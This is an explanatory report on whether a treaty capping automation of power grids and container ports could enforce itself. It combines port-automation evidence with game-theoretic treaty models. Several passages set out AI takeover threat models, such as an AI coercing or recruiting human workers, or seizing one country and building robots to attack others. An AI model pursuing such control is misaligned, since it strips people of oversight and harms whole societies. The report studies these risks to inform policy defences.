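# Would a treaty limiting the automation of critical infrastructure enforce itself?

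## Limits on automation as an agreement between sovereign states

An automation limit is an agreed ceiling on how much of the work in critical infrastructure may be done without humans. Critical infrastructure means the physical systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, ports, rail and fuel supply. Machines already do much of this work, and how much more they should do usually depends on cost and reliability. Some writers on AI safety also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against human wishes and in a way people cannot reverse. They point out that today's AI systems depend on people to generate their electricity and repair the buildings that house them. Those people could refuse to work for a hostile AI, but only if their jobs had not already been automated.

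A limit on automation would protect a country much more if all the large economies kept it than if that country kept it alone, so the idea of a limit soon leads to the idea of a treaty. But no authority above the states could make them honour it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties. They ask which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in its own interest to join and obey.

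### People who could refuse

In May 2023, a week after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about machines smarter than people, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replied with *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thought the warnings skipped a step, because intelligence alone can't do physical work. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a bomb, but building one took tens of thousands of people, billions of dollars and six years, and President Truman decided what to do with it. In Lee's view, an AI with a plan for conquest would be in Szilard's position, and it would also need people to repair the systems it runs on. Phone networks and online services look automatic to their customers, but large staffs constantly fix them. Lee reckoned that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon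 died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. Lee advised keeping people firmly in control of the physical world by taking the computers that run power plants off the internet, stationing human workers on site, and thinking hard before rolling out self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

A human chokepoint is a task in critical infrastructure that a society keeps dependent on human workers, so that the system stops if they refuse to do it. Such tasks are now everywhere, though nobody planned them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Combine harvesters, for example, multiply what a farmer can harvest but cannot run a farm without one. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines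 alone could keep a sector producing something, even if poorly. Machines can take over nearly all the work in a sector before then, so the share of automated work is a poor guide to how much leverage the remaining workers have.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the intuition into a bargaining model. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. In the harshest case the AI cares nothing for people and gives them resources only to pay for what they supply. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without human cooperation. The most it will pay for that cooperation is then 1 − θ. Let x be the share of resources that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. (The model has another threshold, the share that keeps human labour and institutions going at all; it matters only if it is larger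 than x.) A bargain that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

θ < 1 − x.

If people need 30 percent of the resources, a good bargain requires the AI to depend on them for more than 30 percent of its output. The AI's capability does not affect this condition, because greater capability raises its output with and without human help in the same proportion. A highly capable AI that needs line crews therefore still has reason to pay them. But even when the condition is met, an AI with enough bargaining power can hold people to less than they need.

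Mohseni offers all of this as a temporary solution. Leverage gives people time to make AI systems trustworthy, but it runs out as θ rises. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an evolutionary model. Dependence on human upkeep can favour AI systems that behave well, as long as people direct the upkeep towards those systems, but the effect weakens as AI systems become more autonomous.

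One of Mohseni's results bears directly on treaties. If the AI can buy the input it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. This holds however badly the AI needs the input. Mohseni writes about suppliers in general, but the result carries over naturally to countries. If dockworkers in Rotterdam refuse to unload a ship, it can go to Antwerp. Suppliers have leverage only if they control the input jointly.

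### How long AI will need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

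Cotra and Lee both accept that the humanoid robots now on sale are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their AI, which is improving quickly. Lee worries about hands, batteries and above all repairs, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be profitable. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and employers to hire people for the rest. The remaining work is scattered around the world; if an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these remaining tasks. She also does not rule out that a superintelligent system might skip robots and design small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, in which case human dockers and electricians would provide very little protection.

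Sales figures so far look more like Lee's world. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, only a few thousand work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The same article puts the revenue of Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, at $174,362 for the first half of 2026. Robotics & Automation News reports that the logistics firm GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if the trials succeed, though a warehouse is a much easier place to work than a substation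 in a storm.

However, this could change quickly if robot production grows. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed today to sustain the existing AI population. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total shipped will pass ten million in 2033. This is an optimistic estimate of the labor they could supply, because it assumes that each robot can do a person's work and never wears out, and Lee disputes both assumptions. But production could also grow faster. A podcast guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez imagines governments converting car factories to make robots, as they once converted them to make weapons, with superintelligent systems directing the machines.

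The chokepoint could also fail long before AI is self-sufficient. An AI that needs a million people needs something like a society's consent, but Cotra notes that if it needs only a few thousand, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors may be enough. The helpers don't have to be skilled either. *The Industrial Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, predicts a phase in which AI directs human manual workers before robots can replace them, because this requires progress only in thinking, not in machinery. Lee also finds it plausible that this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. Workers who follow instructions from an earpiece are easy to replace, so anyone designing a limit should count the people whose refusal would stop something,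 rather than everyone on the payroll.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that takeover scenarios badly underrate supply chains and the time it takes to move material around the world. If that is right, human chokepoints are strong, but the danger is also remote, and a costly treaty against it is harder to justify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by contrast, describes competition pushing firms and governments to hand more and more to AI, until essential infrastructure cannot be separated from it without risking collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise describe people gradually losing influence through delegation and dependence, with no single disaster. Such dependence seems to me the most awkward problem for the proposal, because a crew that shut down the grid would also cut power to hospitals.

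### A limit to reason with

The running example here is a limit that would require people to hold at least half of the control and maintenance posts in every power grid and every large container port, and to have the physical means to stop the system. Half is measured against 2025 staffing, adjusted for how much electricity or freight the site handles. Without a fixed base year, a port that cut its posts from 1,000 to 10 could comply with five people.

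The crews must also be able to manage without AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* warns that the manual skills of hospital and utility staff decline when they rely on AI tools, and recommends deliberately designing and testing human fallback. The example therefore includes a yearly drill in which the crew runs the site with its AI systems switched off. The drill partly answers the worry about hospitals, because a crew that has practised running the grid by hand can cut off an AI without cutting off everyone else. The figure of half used in the example is a round number that isn't based on a study.

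A state that keeps to the treaty's limit on automation practises restraint, meaning it automates less than it would if it considered only its own advantage. Breaking the limit after joining the treaty is defection.

### Why restraint in one country protects the others

A state's own limit on automation may not protect it from an AI takeover that begins in another country. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI gains power in one country with the help of people it has persuaded, builds a large robotic infrastructure there, and then attacks the rest of the world. Human crews in other countries' ports and power stations would not prevent the AI from gaining power or building that infrastructure. Forethought adds that the faster robots and factories multiply, the sooner AI could overthrow humanity, since many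 routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

When a state keeps people working in its grid and ports, it makes itself a worse base for a takeover, which also makes its neighbours safer. This protection is what economists call a public good, because the state cannot exclude its neighbours from it or charge them for it, and protecting one neighbour leaves no less protection for the others. Restraint is only partly a public good, because a state's own citizens also gain from having crews at home who can refuse. It is harder to say how much each additional restraining state lowers the danger, since a single fully automated country might be enough for a takeover.

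An invented example shows how the limit can fail. Ten identical states each decide whether to keep it. A state that keeps it gives up 3 units and reduces every state's expected loss, including its own, by 1 unit. If all ten keep it, each gains 10 and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7. If one state automates freely, it gains 9 from the others' restraint and gives up nothing, while the other nine net 6 each. Whatever the others do, a state that keeps the limit gives up 3 units and gets only 1 back from its own restraint, so it does better by automating. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up with 0 instead of 7.

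That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The state that took 9 while its neighbours held back was a free rider, because it benefited from the lower risk produced by others' restraint without restraining itself. If restraint meant giving up less than 1 unit, every state would keep the limit without a treaty. Other payoffs would produce other games.

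Signing a treaty does not by itself change the payoffs in this example. A state that signs and then automates still gets 9. The agreement can enforce itself only if a state that leaves loses something it would have kept by staying, perhaps because the remaining members respond by relaxing their own limits on automation.

### From cartels to treaties

The formal version of this idea began with the study of price-fixing cartels. A cartel keeps prices high by limiting its members' output, and a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price while selling as much as it likes. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues asked when such a group would hold together. According to VoxEU, economists who adopted their approach call a coalition stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, and they also require that members do better together than with no cooperation at all. In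 *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the idea to countries that share an environmental resource and have no third party to enforce their agreement, with countries in place of firms and pollution cuts in place of output cuts. Barrett also modelled treaties as repeated games in which cheats are punished. Both approaches gave discouraging results when many countries share the resource.

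*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory from environmental agreements to childhood vaccination. Infected travellers cross borders, so a country with high coverage also protects its neighbours, which gives them a reason to vaccinate less and save money. In the model, each country first decides whether to join a coalition. Members then choose the coverage that minimises their combined costs of vaccination and disease, while each outsider minimises only its own costs. The coalition raises its coverage when a country joins, which rewards the newcomer, and lowers it when a country leaves, which punishes both the leaver and the remaining members. In an example with identical countries, a stable coalition had three members. A coalition could also restrict travel from outside countries, at some cost to both sides, and this made free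 riding less attractive when the restrictions cost little.

The vaccination study is an encouraging precedent because it shows that the method can be applied wherever countries share a danger, the precaution is expensive and there is no outside enforcer. But epidemiologists can estimate how an infection spreads and how much harm it does, and nobody has comparable data on AI takeover. There also appears to be no published model that applies the theory of self-enforcing treaties to limits on automating infrastructure. The application to grids and ports in this report is therefore largely a new extension with illustrative numbers, and it deserves less trust than the treaty models it is based on. A country that free-rides on other countries' vaccination saves the price of the vaccines, whereas a state that automates its ports and power stations while its competitors hold back may also gain an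 advantage over them.

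## What a state gains by automating while others hold back

A state that breaks an automation limit can gain in four ways. It can save money at home, mainly on wages, whatever other countries do. It can take trade, investment or market share from countries that automate less. Its ports and power stations can keep running through a war or an emergency that would stop a competitor's. It can also gain know-how by going first that latecomers cannot quickly copy.

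If every country automates equally, each saves on wages but none gains an advantage over the others. A government that cares mostly about saving on wages will therefore want to automate regardless of what its competitors do, while one that mostly fears losing trade might be content to hold back as long as its competitors do too.

Most of the hard evidence comes from container terminals, where cranes move containers between ships, storage stacks, trucks and trains. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 terminals with some automation, or 9 percent of the world's main ones. Fifty automate only the stacking in the yard. The rest also use driverless vehicles, and some have automated or remote-controlled quay cranes, which load and unload the ships.

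### Savings on wages

Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis report in *Container Terminal Automation* (2023) that dockworkers' pay can be as much as half of a conventional terminal's operating costs. They surveyed senior managers at 32 of the 62 automated terminals then in operation, who scored their reasons for automating and the resulting benefits on a scale of 0 to 7. Managers at all but one of the terminals reported saving on labour, and twelve gave these savings the top score. But seven reported only minor savings, six of them at semi-automated terminals in the United States and Europe. The scores reflect managers' satisfaction rather than the amount saved, and managers who championed an expensive project may be inclined to rate it favourably.

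The savings from automation depend partly on whether an employer can cut jobs. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and equipment makers. Some US union agreements require a minimum number of workers or reserve certain tasks for members, and a few ports and operators told GAO that this can reduce the savings. A study commissioned by the dockworkers' union estimated that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 percent of roughly 13,000 jobs, SupplyChainBrain reports. A manager at an automated terminal in Xiamen claims a much deeper cut, of 70 percent of frontline staff, in an article on the Fujian Provincial Government's website (2026).

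Lower wage bills do not always mean lower total costs, because the machines are expensive. A few US ports and operators told GAO that automated cranes and vehicles could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time they would be due for replacement. In the survey by Knatz and colleagues, every terminal reported some reduction in cost per container, but the average reduction was smaller than managers had expected. The UCLA Labor Center, which studied the same Californian ports, found little evidence anywhere in the world that automation earned a positive return.

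A country may also save less than the company that runs the terminal, because dockers lose the wages that the company saves. The country as a whole gains only if the dockers find other useful work and the extra profit doesn't go to a foreign owner.

### Whether automated ports move more cargo

Studies fairly consistently find that automation cuts labour costs, but their findings differ on throughput, the amount of cargo a terminal handles in a given time. The best-known sceptical study is *Container Port Automation*, published in 2021 by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. It concluded that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more, according to Freight News. Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned* reports that productivity did improve at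 some gateway terminals (those that serve the country behind them) with consistent cargo volumes.

GAO searched for studies published since 2018 and didn't find enough to draw broad conclusions. Most of the people it interviewed thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity, but two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Both can be right, because automated cranes can stack containers more tightly. A city terminal with no room to expand can therefore hold more containers even if each crane works more slowly.

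The argument over whether automation makes ports more productive has been most bitter in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents the employers, published a study in which the automated terminals there processed containers faster than the conventional ones, at times more than twice as fast. A union-funded study reached the opposite conclusion. According to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*, it cited the International Transport Forum for the claim that automated ports are 7 to 15 percent less productive. But Knatz and colleagues attribute the same range to the consultancy McKinsey, which based it on a particular sample of ports, so the two citations should not be counted as separate findings. Knatz and colleagues also report that the automated TraPac terminal in Los Angeles was planned to handle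 27 crane moves an hour but at first handled only 20.

A newer study, *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025), compares 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean. It scores each port's efficiency by comparing the containers it handled with the land, quays and equipment it used, relative to the best performers. More automated ports scored slightly lower. One standard deviation more automation went with a drop of about 0.04 or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model included revenue. With 20 ports, a difference that small could easily be chance, and the method can't show that automation caused it. The automation index also counts digital platforms and innovation projects, so it partly measures how modern a port is rather than how few people work there. The efficiency score ignores labour, so a port that moved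 the same cargo with half the dockers would score no better.

Chinese sources report much larger gains. Phase IV of Shanghai's Yangshan port, the world's largest automated container terminal, is about 30 percent more efficient than traditional operations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026). Its fastest crane has moved more than 60 containers in an hour. In 2025 the terminal handled over 8 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units; a forty-foot container counts as two), an average of about 31 TEU per hour for each of its 29 quay cranes. That average includes idle hours, but it suggests that the record is far above the usual rate. The Xiamen terminal claims a 20 percent gain in efficiency. Neither claim comes with a description of the conventional terminal used for comparison, and volume as large as Yangshan's would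 help any terminal, automated or not.

International rankings are also inconclusive. The World Bank and S&P Global rank more than 400 ports by how long ships spend in them. Schuler (2025) reports in *East Asia Container Ports Dominate Global Efficiency Rankings as U.S. Lags* that Yangshan came first for the third time running in the edition covering the years to 2024. A year later it had dropped out of the top five, though it had just as many robots. According to LaRocco, Los Angeles ranked 88th in 2025, behind Philadelphia at 48th. Congestion and diverted ships can evidently outweigh any gains from automation. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that automation raises throughput at very large, well-run terminals with steady cargo and does little for others.

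### What it costs to keep the crews

The example limit from the previous section lets a port automate up to half of its posts, so a port that complies gives up only the savings beyond that point. Suppose that wages make up 50 of every 100 dollars a conventional terminal spends on operations, that all posts pay the same, and that without a treaty the terminal would cut its posts by 70 percent, as Xiamen says it did. Its wage bill would fall to 15 dollars without the treaty, but only to 25 under the limit. The limit would therefore cost the terminal 10 dollars, or 6 if wages start at 30 dollars instead of 50, minus the price of the extra machines. A state working out what it would gain by cheating should count only these extra savings, because the treaty already allows the rest.

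Slower service could add to the cost, although the evidence on throughput is consistent with anything from no loss to something like Yangshan's 30 percent. The yearly drill would add little by comparison. Even if a drill stopped Yangshan's Phase IV for a day, it would delay about 22,000 TEU, or less than 0.3 percent of the year's cargo. Keeping equipment that a crew could still run by hand would be harder.

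People also make mistakes around heavy machinery, and some get hurt. Safety was the most important reason for automating in the survey by Knatz and colleagues. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, and had none in the months after it adopted automated gantry cranes. So if a treaty keeps people working beside the cranes, some of them will probably be injured.

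Moving the operators to a control room would prevent many of those injuries, but it would also weaken the human chokepoint. At a trade show in 2022, staff in Beijing controlled equipment at the Xiamen terminal from 1,700 kilometres away. Operators at that distance can't pull a switch at the terminal, and an AI that controlled the network could cut them off. A limit that counts remote operators as crew would save lives and money, but it would lose much of the protection it was meant to provide.

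Strikes create an even more direct conflict, because crews who can refuse to work for a hostile AI can also refuse to work for their employer. In October 2024, 45,000 US dockworkers walked out for three days while their union was resisting automation (Fortune, 2024). The Dispatch's *The High Cost of Labor Strife at U.S. Ports* cites a 2006 Congressional Budget Office estimate that an unexpected seven-day strike at Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost between $65 million and $150 million a day. Eleven of the terminals that Knatz and colleagues surveyed reported that automation had helped protect them from disruptions such as illness and labour disputes. A government could ban strikes and still leave workers the physical means to stop the port, but the ban would work only as long as they chose to obey it.

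The United States already limits port automation to some extent without a treaty. American Action Forum's *The U.S. Port Competition Problem* criticizes the latest contract for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts for raising wages while restricting automation. Four of the ten largest US container ports use automated equipment to handle cargo, compared with nine of the ten large foreign ports that GAO selected. Smaller cargo volumes, rather than restraint, explain part of the gap. Still, the US has remained a major trading nation even though many of its own businesses consider its ports backward, which suggests that a large economy can bear the cost of restraint.

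### Ports compete across borders and waterworks do not

US employers often warn about lost trade. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* predicts continued economic erosion on the West Coast if its terminals fail to modernise, with cargo and jobs at risk of moving to competing ports. But in its 2022 study, the association was worried about cargo moving to the East and Gulf coasts. A container that goes through Savannah instead of Long Beach takes business from a Californian port but not from the United States. Lost cargo creates rivalry between countries only when it moves to another country's ports.

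Transshipment is the business a port can lose most easily, because the containers only change ships there and could do so in another country. A port that wins this traffic can gain more than handling fees. *Transshipment Hubs, Trade, and Supply Chains* (Do, Ganapati and colleagues, 2025) finds that most US imports, especially those from smaller countries, change ships at a few key hubs. It uses the layout of the shipping network to separate cause from coincidence, and finds that this traffic increases a hub's imports from the countries it serves and its exports of goods made further down the supply chain. *Potential Impacts of Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, suggests that shipping lines may send their largest ships to automated terminals, which would increase competition between hubs.

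Singapore, whose port traffic is largely transshipment, told GAO that this was a key consideration in its decision to automate. But Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between transshipment and automation across the world's automated terminals, and the International Transport Forum found productivity gains at gateway terminals rather than at transshipment hubs. So automation has the weakest record of raising productivity in transshipment, where higher productivity would win the most trade from other countries.

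Even a large improvement in ports has a fairly modest effect on trade. Tsagkaris and Moschovou cite World Bank research in which better port efficiency could reduce shipping costs by up to 14 percent and raise exports by up to 2.2 percent. These figures cover efficiency from any source, including better management. Much of the extra trade would also be new rather than taken from competitors, and foreign customers would share the benefit, so a state would gain some fraction of the 2.2 percent at its rivals' expense.

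Governments can try to keep more of the benefit. *Ports, Technology and Inter-City Trade* (Juhász, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) finds that state-owned Chinese terminal operators handle a growing share of the world's container traffic. Their involvement improves port operations overall, but the efficiency gains go mostly to Chinese ships. Although this finding concerns who runs a terminal rather than how many people work there, it shows that a state can turn efficient infrastructure into an advantage for its own firms. That would make other states more nervous about letting it automate alone.

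Data centres compete internationally as well, since a customer can send computing work abroad in a fraction of a second. But a staffing rule might have little effect on where operators build, because they spend far more on chips and electricity than on staff. A rule that delayed construction would matter more.

At the other extreme, a country that automates its waterworks takes no customers from other countries, since nobody in Lyon can buy tap water from a utility in Ohio. Local power grids are similar, although cheaper electricity helps exporters a little. If grid workers' wages were a tenth of the price of electricity, and electricity were a twentieth of a factory's costs, eliminating all those wages would reduce the factory's costs by half a percent.

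Good measurements of what automation saves are much scarcer for grids and water systems than for ports. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, instead classify tasks by how much human control they need. They would leave the balancing of a power grid to machines because it happens within milliseconds, too fast for people. They want human approval before an AI restores service or reconfigures a network, and human command in a large crisis. If they are right, a sensible grid operator would keep people in many of the posts most relevant to an automation limit even without a treaty, so a state would lose little by holding back. The closest thing to a measured gain outside container handling also comes from a port. In another state media claim, China Daily (2025) reports that a fully automated ore terminal at Yantai loads and unloads over 20 percent more efficiently than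 with traditional methods.

### Advantages in a crisis and from going first

The military value of automated infrastructure is mostly conjecture. An army needs ports, railways and electricity, and a port without dockworkers could keep loading ships under bombardment or during an epidemic. But a single successful cyberattack might stop all the loading, and a few of the people GAO interviewed thought that connecting more equipment to the internet made ports more vulnerable. Automated cranes also have trouble with fog, heavy rain and situations their programmers didn't expect, and such situations are common in war.

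Civilian emergencies illustrate why it is unclear whether full automation helps or hurts in a crisis. LaRocco reports that when disruption in the Strait of Hormuz reduced shipping there to a trickle in 2026, diverted ships tended to arrive in clumps at other ports, which could quickly become overwhelmed. Efficient ports cope better with such surges. But Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures unlike anything in their training data, while people are better at improvising, even if stress makes their judgement worse. A defence ministry may well assume that automation helps, and the temptation to defect depends on what governments believe.

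There is more evidence about know-how. The automated terminal at Qingdao managed 26.1 crane moves an hour when it opened in 2017, and its record rose to 47.6 by December 2020 and 52.1 by August 2021, according to Xie (2021), in *Automated port moves cargo at record speed*. In May 2025 it averaged 62.62 TEU per crane per hour while unloading one ship, using control software written by the port group itself, according to Port Technology International's *Qingdao Port’s automated terminal breaks container handling record* (2025). Records set on good days exaggerate the improvement in ordinary performance, but operators still seem to learn a lot by running these terminals. Managers in the survey by Knatz and colleagues had rated testing new technology low among their reasons for automating, but the benefits of testing it exceeded their expectations by a wide margin, particularly in Europe and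 Pacific Asia. China has 52 automated container and bulk terminals to learn from, and has turned some of the lessons into national design standards, according to China Daily (2025).

Such a lead may not last. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, yet one of its newer automated terminals, APM Terminals' Maasvlakte 2, failed to match the productivity of an older conventional terminal nearby, which the company blamed on insufficient volume. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* describes how equipment became more standard and cheaper from the early 2010s. A latecomer can therefore buy much of what the pioneers had to work out. It would be harder to catch up with software that a port group writes for itself and keeps secret.

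### How strong the temptation is

A limit that added 10 percent to operating costs would cost a port complex handling 20 million TEU a year, about the size of Los Angeles and Long Beach together, $200 million a year, assuming that handling each TEU costs $100. If defecting also avoided one week-long strike every five years, the defector would gain another $90 million to $210 million a year at the Congressional Budget Office's 2006 figures. The $100 and the frequency of strikes are guesses, but strikes could plausibly matter about as much as wages. For a large country, a few hundred million dollars a year is a small price if the danger of an AI takeover is at all serious. The same amount would matter much more to a small state that depends on a single transshipment hub.

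The two gains also come at different levels of automation. A port that secretly cuts its crew from 50 percent of the old posts to 40 percent saves some wages straight away, but the remaining workers can still shut it down. It escapes strikes only when it can do without all of them, and even highly automated terminals still send people aboard ships to secure the containers. A state therefore gains little from minor cheating, and gets the larger benefit, freedom from strikes, only when it no longer needs any workers who could halt its infrastructure.

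All of these estimates may soon be too low. Knatz and colleagues ran their survey in 2021, and GAO collected its evidence by early 2024, before the latest improvements in AI. Much of the expense that deterred operators came from rebuilding terminals around special cranes and vehicles. The Xiamen terminal now uses driverless trucks. One of its managers says they require no new infrastructure or pause in operations, and cut the cost of upgrading by about 70 percent compared with the older guided vehicles. If other ports can do the same, they could recover their investment in much less than the 10 to 20 years reported to GAO, and the gain from breaking a limit would grow each year the limit stayed in force.

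## Prisoners' dilemma, assurance game or chicken

Whether such a gain would lead a government to break an automation limit depends on how much danger its own automation would add, which can depend on what other states are doing. A game between two states can model this choice. Each state either restrains, by keeping the limit, or automates as much as it likes. The game is newly constructed for critical infrastructure, not taken from a published model, and its numbers are only illustrative.

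### Two tests for restraint

Measure every payoff against a world in which both states keep the limit and no takeover happens. The game then needs the following quantities:

- g, the gain to a state that automates while the other restrains
- s, the loss to a state that restrains while the other automates
- d, the gain to each state if both automate
- L, the loss to each state from an AI takeover
- p₀, p₁ and p₂, the probability of a takeover when zero, one or two states automate

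The values of g, s and d depend on wages, trade, crises and know-how. If both states automate, they save on wages but take nothing from each other, so d should be smaller than g. Each state's payoff is its gain or loss minus its expected loss from a takeover, which is the probability of a takeover multiplied by L.

| | The other state restrains | The other state automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that restrains gets** | −p₀L | −s − p₁L |
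| **A state that automates gets** | g − p₁L | d − p₂L |

Suppose the other state restrains. By the left-hand column, restraining too is at least as good as automating if

(p₁ − p₀)L ≥ g.

The left side is the expected damage that a state adds by automating alone. We can call this the lead test because it applies to a state that would be the only one to automate.

Now suppose the other state automates. By the right-hand column, restraint is at least as good if

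(p₂ − p₁)L ≥ d + s.

Call this the follow test. The state has more at stake here than d, because by automating it also stops losing s.

A state that fails both tests does better by automating, regardless of what the other does. If both states fail them but prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation, which requires (p₂ − p₀)L > d, they are in a prisoners' dilemma. If they prefer mutual automation, the game is a deadlock, and a treaty would make both worse off.

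If states pass the lead test but fail the follow test, each wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If they fail the lead test but pass the follow test, each wants to do the opposite of the other, which makes it chicken. A state that passes both tests restrains itself whatever the other does, so it doesn't need a treaty to make it.

Deadlock can't occur if a state passes either test. A state that passes the lead test believes one automator adds at least g to its expected losses. Two automators presumably add at least as much, and g is more than d. A state that passes the follow test believes the second automator alone adds at least d + s.

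### Five sets of numbers

Let L = 100, g = 3, s = 4 and d = 1. Changing only the takeover risks can then produce each of these games.

| Risk with 0, 1 and 2 automators | Both restrain | Automate alone | Restrain alone | Both automate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1%, 4% | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0, 5%, 9% | 0 | −2 | −9 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 0, 1%, 8% | 0 | 2 | −5 | −7 | Chicken |
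| 0, 5%, 12% | 0 | −2 | −9 | −11 | Restraint is always better |
| 0, 0.2%, 0.5% | 0 | 2.8 | −4.2 | 0.5 | Deadlock |

In the prisoners' dilemma, a state that automates alone adds one percentage point of risk, so it takes on 1 unit of expected loss but gains 3. If the other state has already automated, joining in adds 3 units of expected loss but brings a gain of 5. Both states therefore automate and get −3 each, when they could have had 0 if neither had automated.

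In the assurance game, a state that automates alone adds five points of risk, so it loses 5 units and gains 3. Neither state wants to break the limit while the other keeps it, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But mutual automation is also an equilibrium. Once one state has automated, the other would add only four more points of risk by following, and it prefers that to falling behind.

In chicken, most of the danger arises when the second state automates, so each state wants to be the only one to automate. If a state can convince its rival that it will automate no matter what, the rival's best reply is to restrain and accept −5 instead of −7. A government might therefore hurry to remove the manual controls in its ports, so that it could not bring its crews back even if it changed its mind. If both governments do this, each gets −7, the worst result for either in this game.

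Making governments more afraid of a takeover turns a prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game only for some patterns of risk. The type of game depends as much on how the risk rises from the first automator to the second as on L, the loss from a takeover. If the risks with zero, one and two automators are 0, 5 and 9 percent, the game is an assurance game when L is between 60 and 125, and above that restraint is always better. If they are 0, 1 and 4 percent, raising L from 100 doesn't change the type of game until about 167, where it becomes chicken and remains so until L reaches 300. So a campaign that persuaded two governments to take the danger more seriously could leave each trying to push the other into restraining.

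If one automated country is enough to create the whole danger, p₂ equals p₁ and the follow test fails however large L is. Once its rival has automated, the second state can't make itself safer by holding back, so it may as well automate too and save the money.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

A state in the assurance game has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the probability it puts on the other state restraining. With the numbers above, restraining gives 0 with probability q and −9 otherwise, for an expected payoff of −9 + 9q. Automating gives −2 with probability q and −8 otherwise, or −8 + 6q. Restraint is at least as good when

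−9 + 9q ≥ −8 + 6q, which means q ≥ 1/3.

A state should therefore keep the limit if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that its partner will. This threshold is low, and two governments that had signed a treaty and inspected each other's ports could probably meet it.

The threshold is b/(a + b), where a is the margin by which a state passes the lead test (here 5 − 3 = 2) and b is the margin by which it fails the follow test (here 5 − 4 = 1). If a state lost 6 units by being left behind instead of 4, b would rise to 3 and the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 3/5, even though cheating on a faithful partner would be no more attractive than before. A state can therefore refuse to restrain itself purely because it fears being the only one to do so.

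Lowering s is therefore one way to make the agreement easier to trust. A government that learns within months that its rival has cheated loses less than one that finds out after ten years, when the rival has lower costs and a decade of experience. Inspections would lower s by revealing cheating sooner, and would also give each side better grounds for raising q.

In chicken, trust has the opposite effect. With the payoffs in the table, a state restrains itself only if it puts the chance of the other doing the same at one half or less, so a government that became confident of its partner's restraint would automate.

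Before any treaty exists, states in an assurance game are likely to be in the bad equilibrium, where each automates because it expects the others to. Ports are already automating, so governments have little reason to expect each other to stop. Even if the payoffs favour mutual restraint, some public event, such as a joint signing followed by inspections, would have to change what governments expect of each other.

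### The dispute over AI races

Most of the published argument about these labels concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most or all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Racing there corresponds to automating, and pausing or slowing down corresponds to restraint. Writers disagree about the label mostly because they assume different things about what governments want, how much the winner gets, and how the danger grows.

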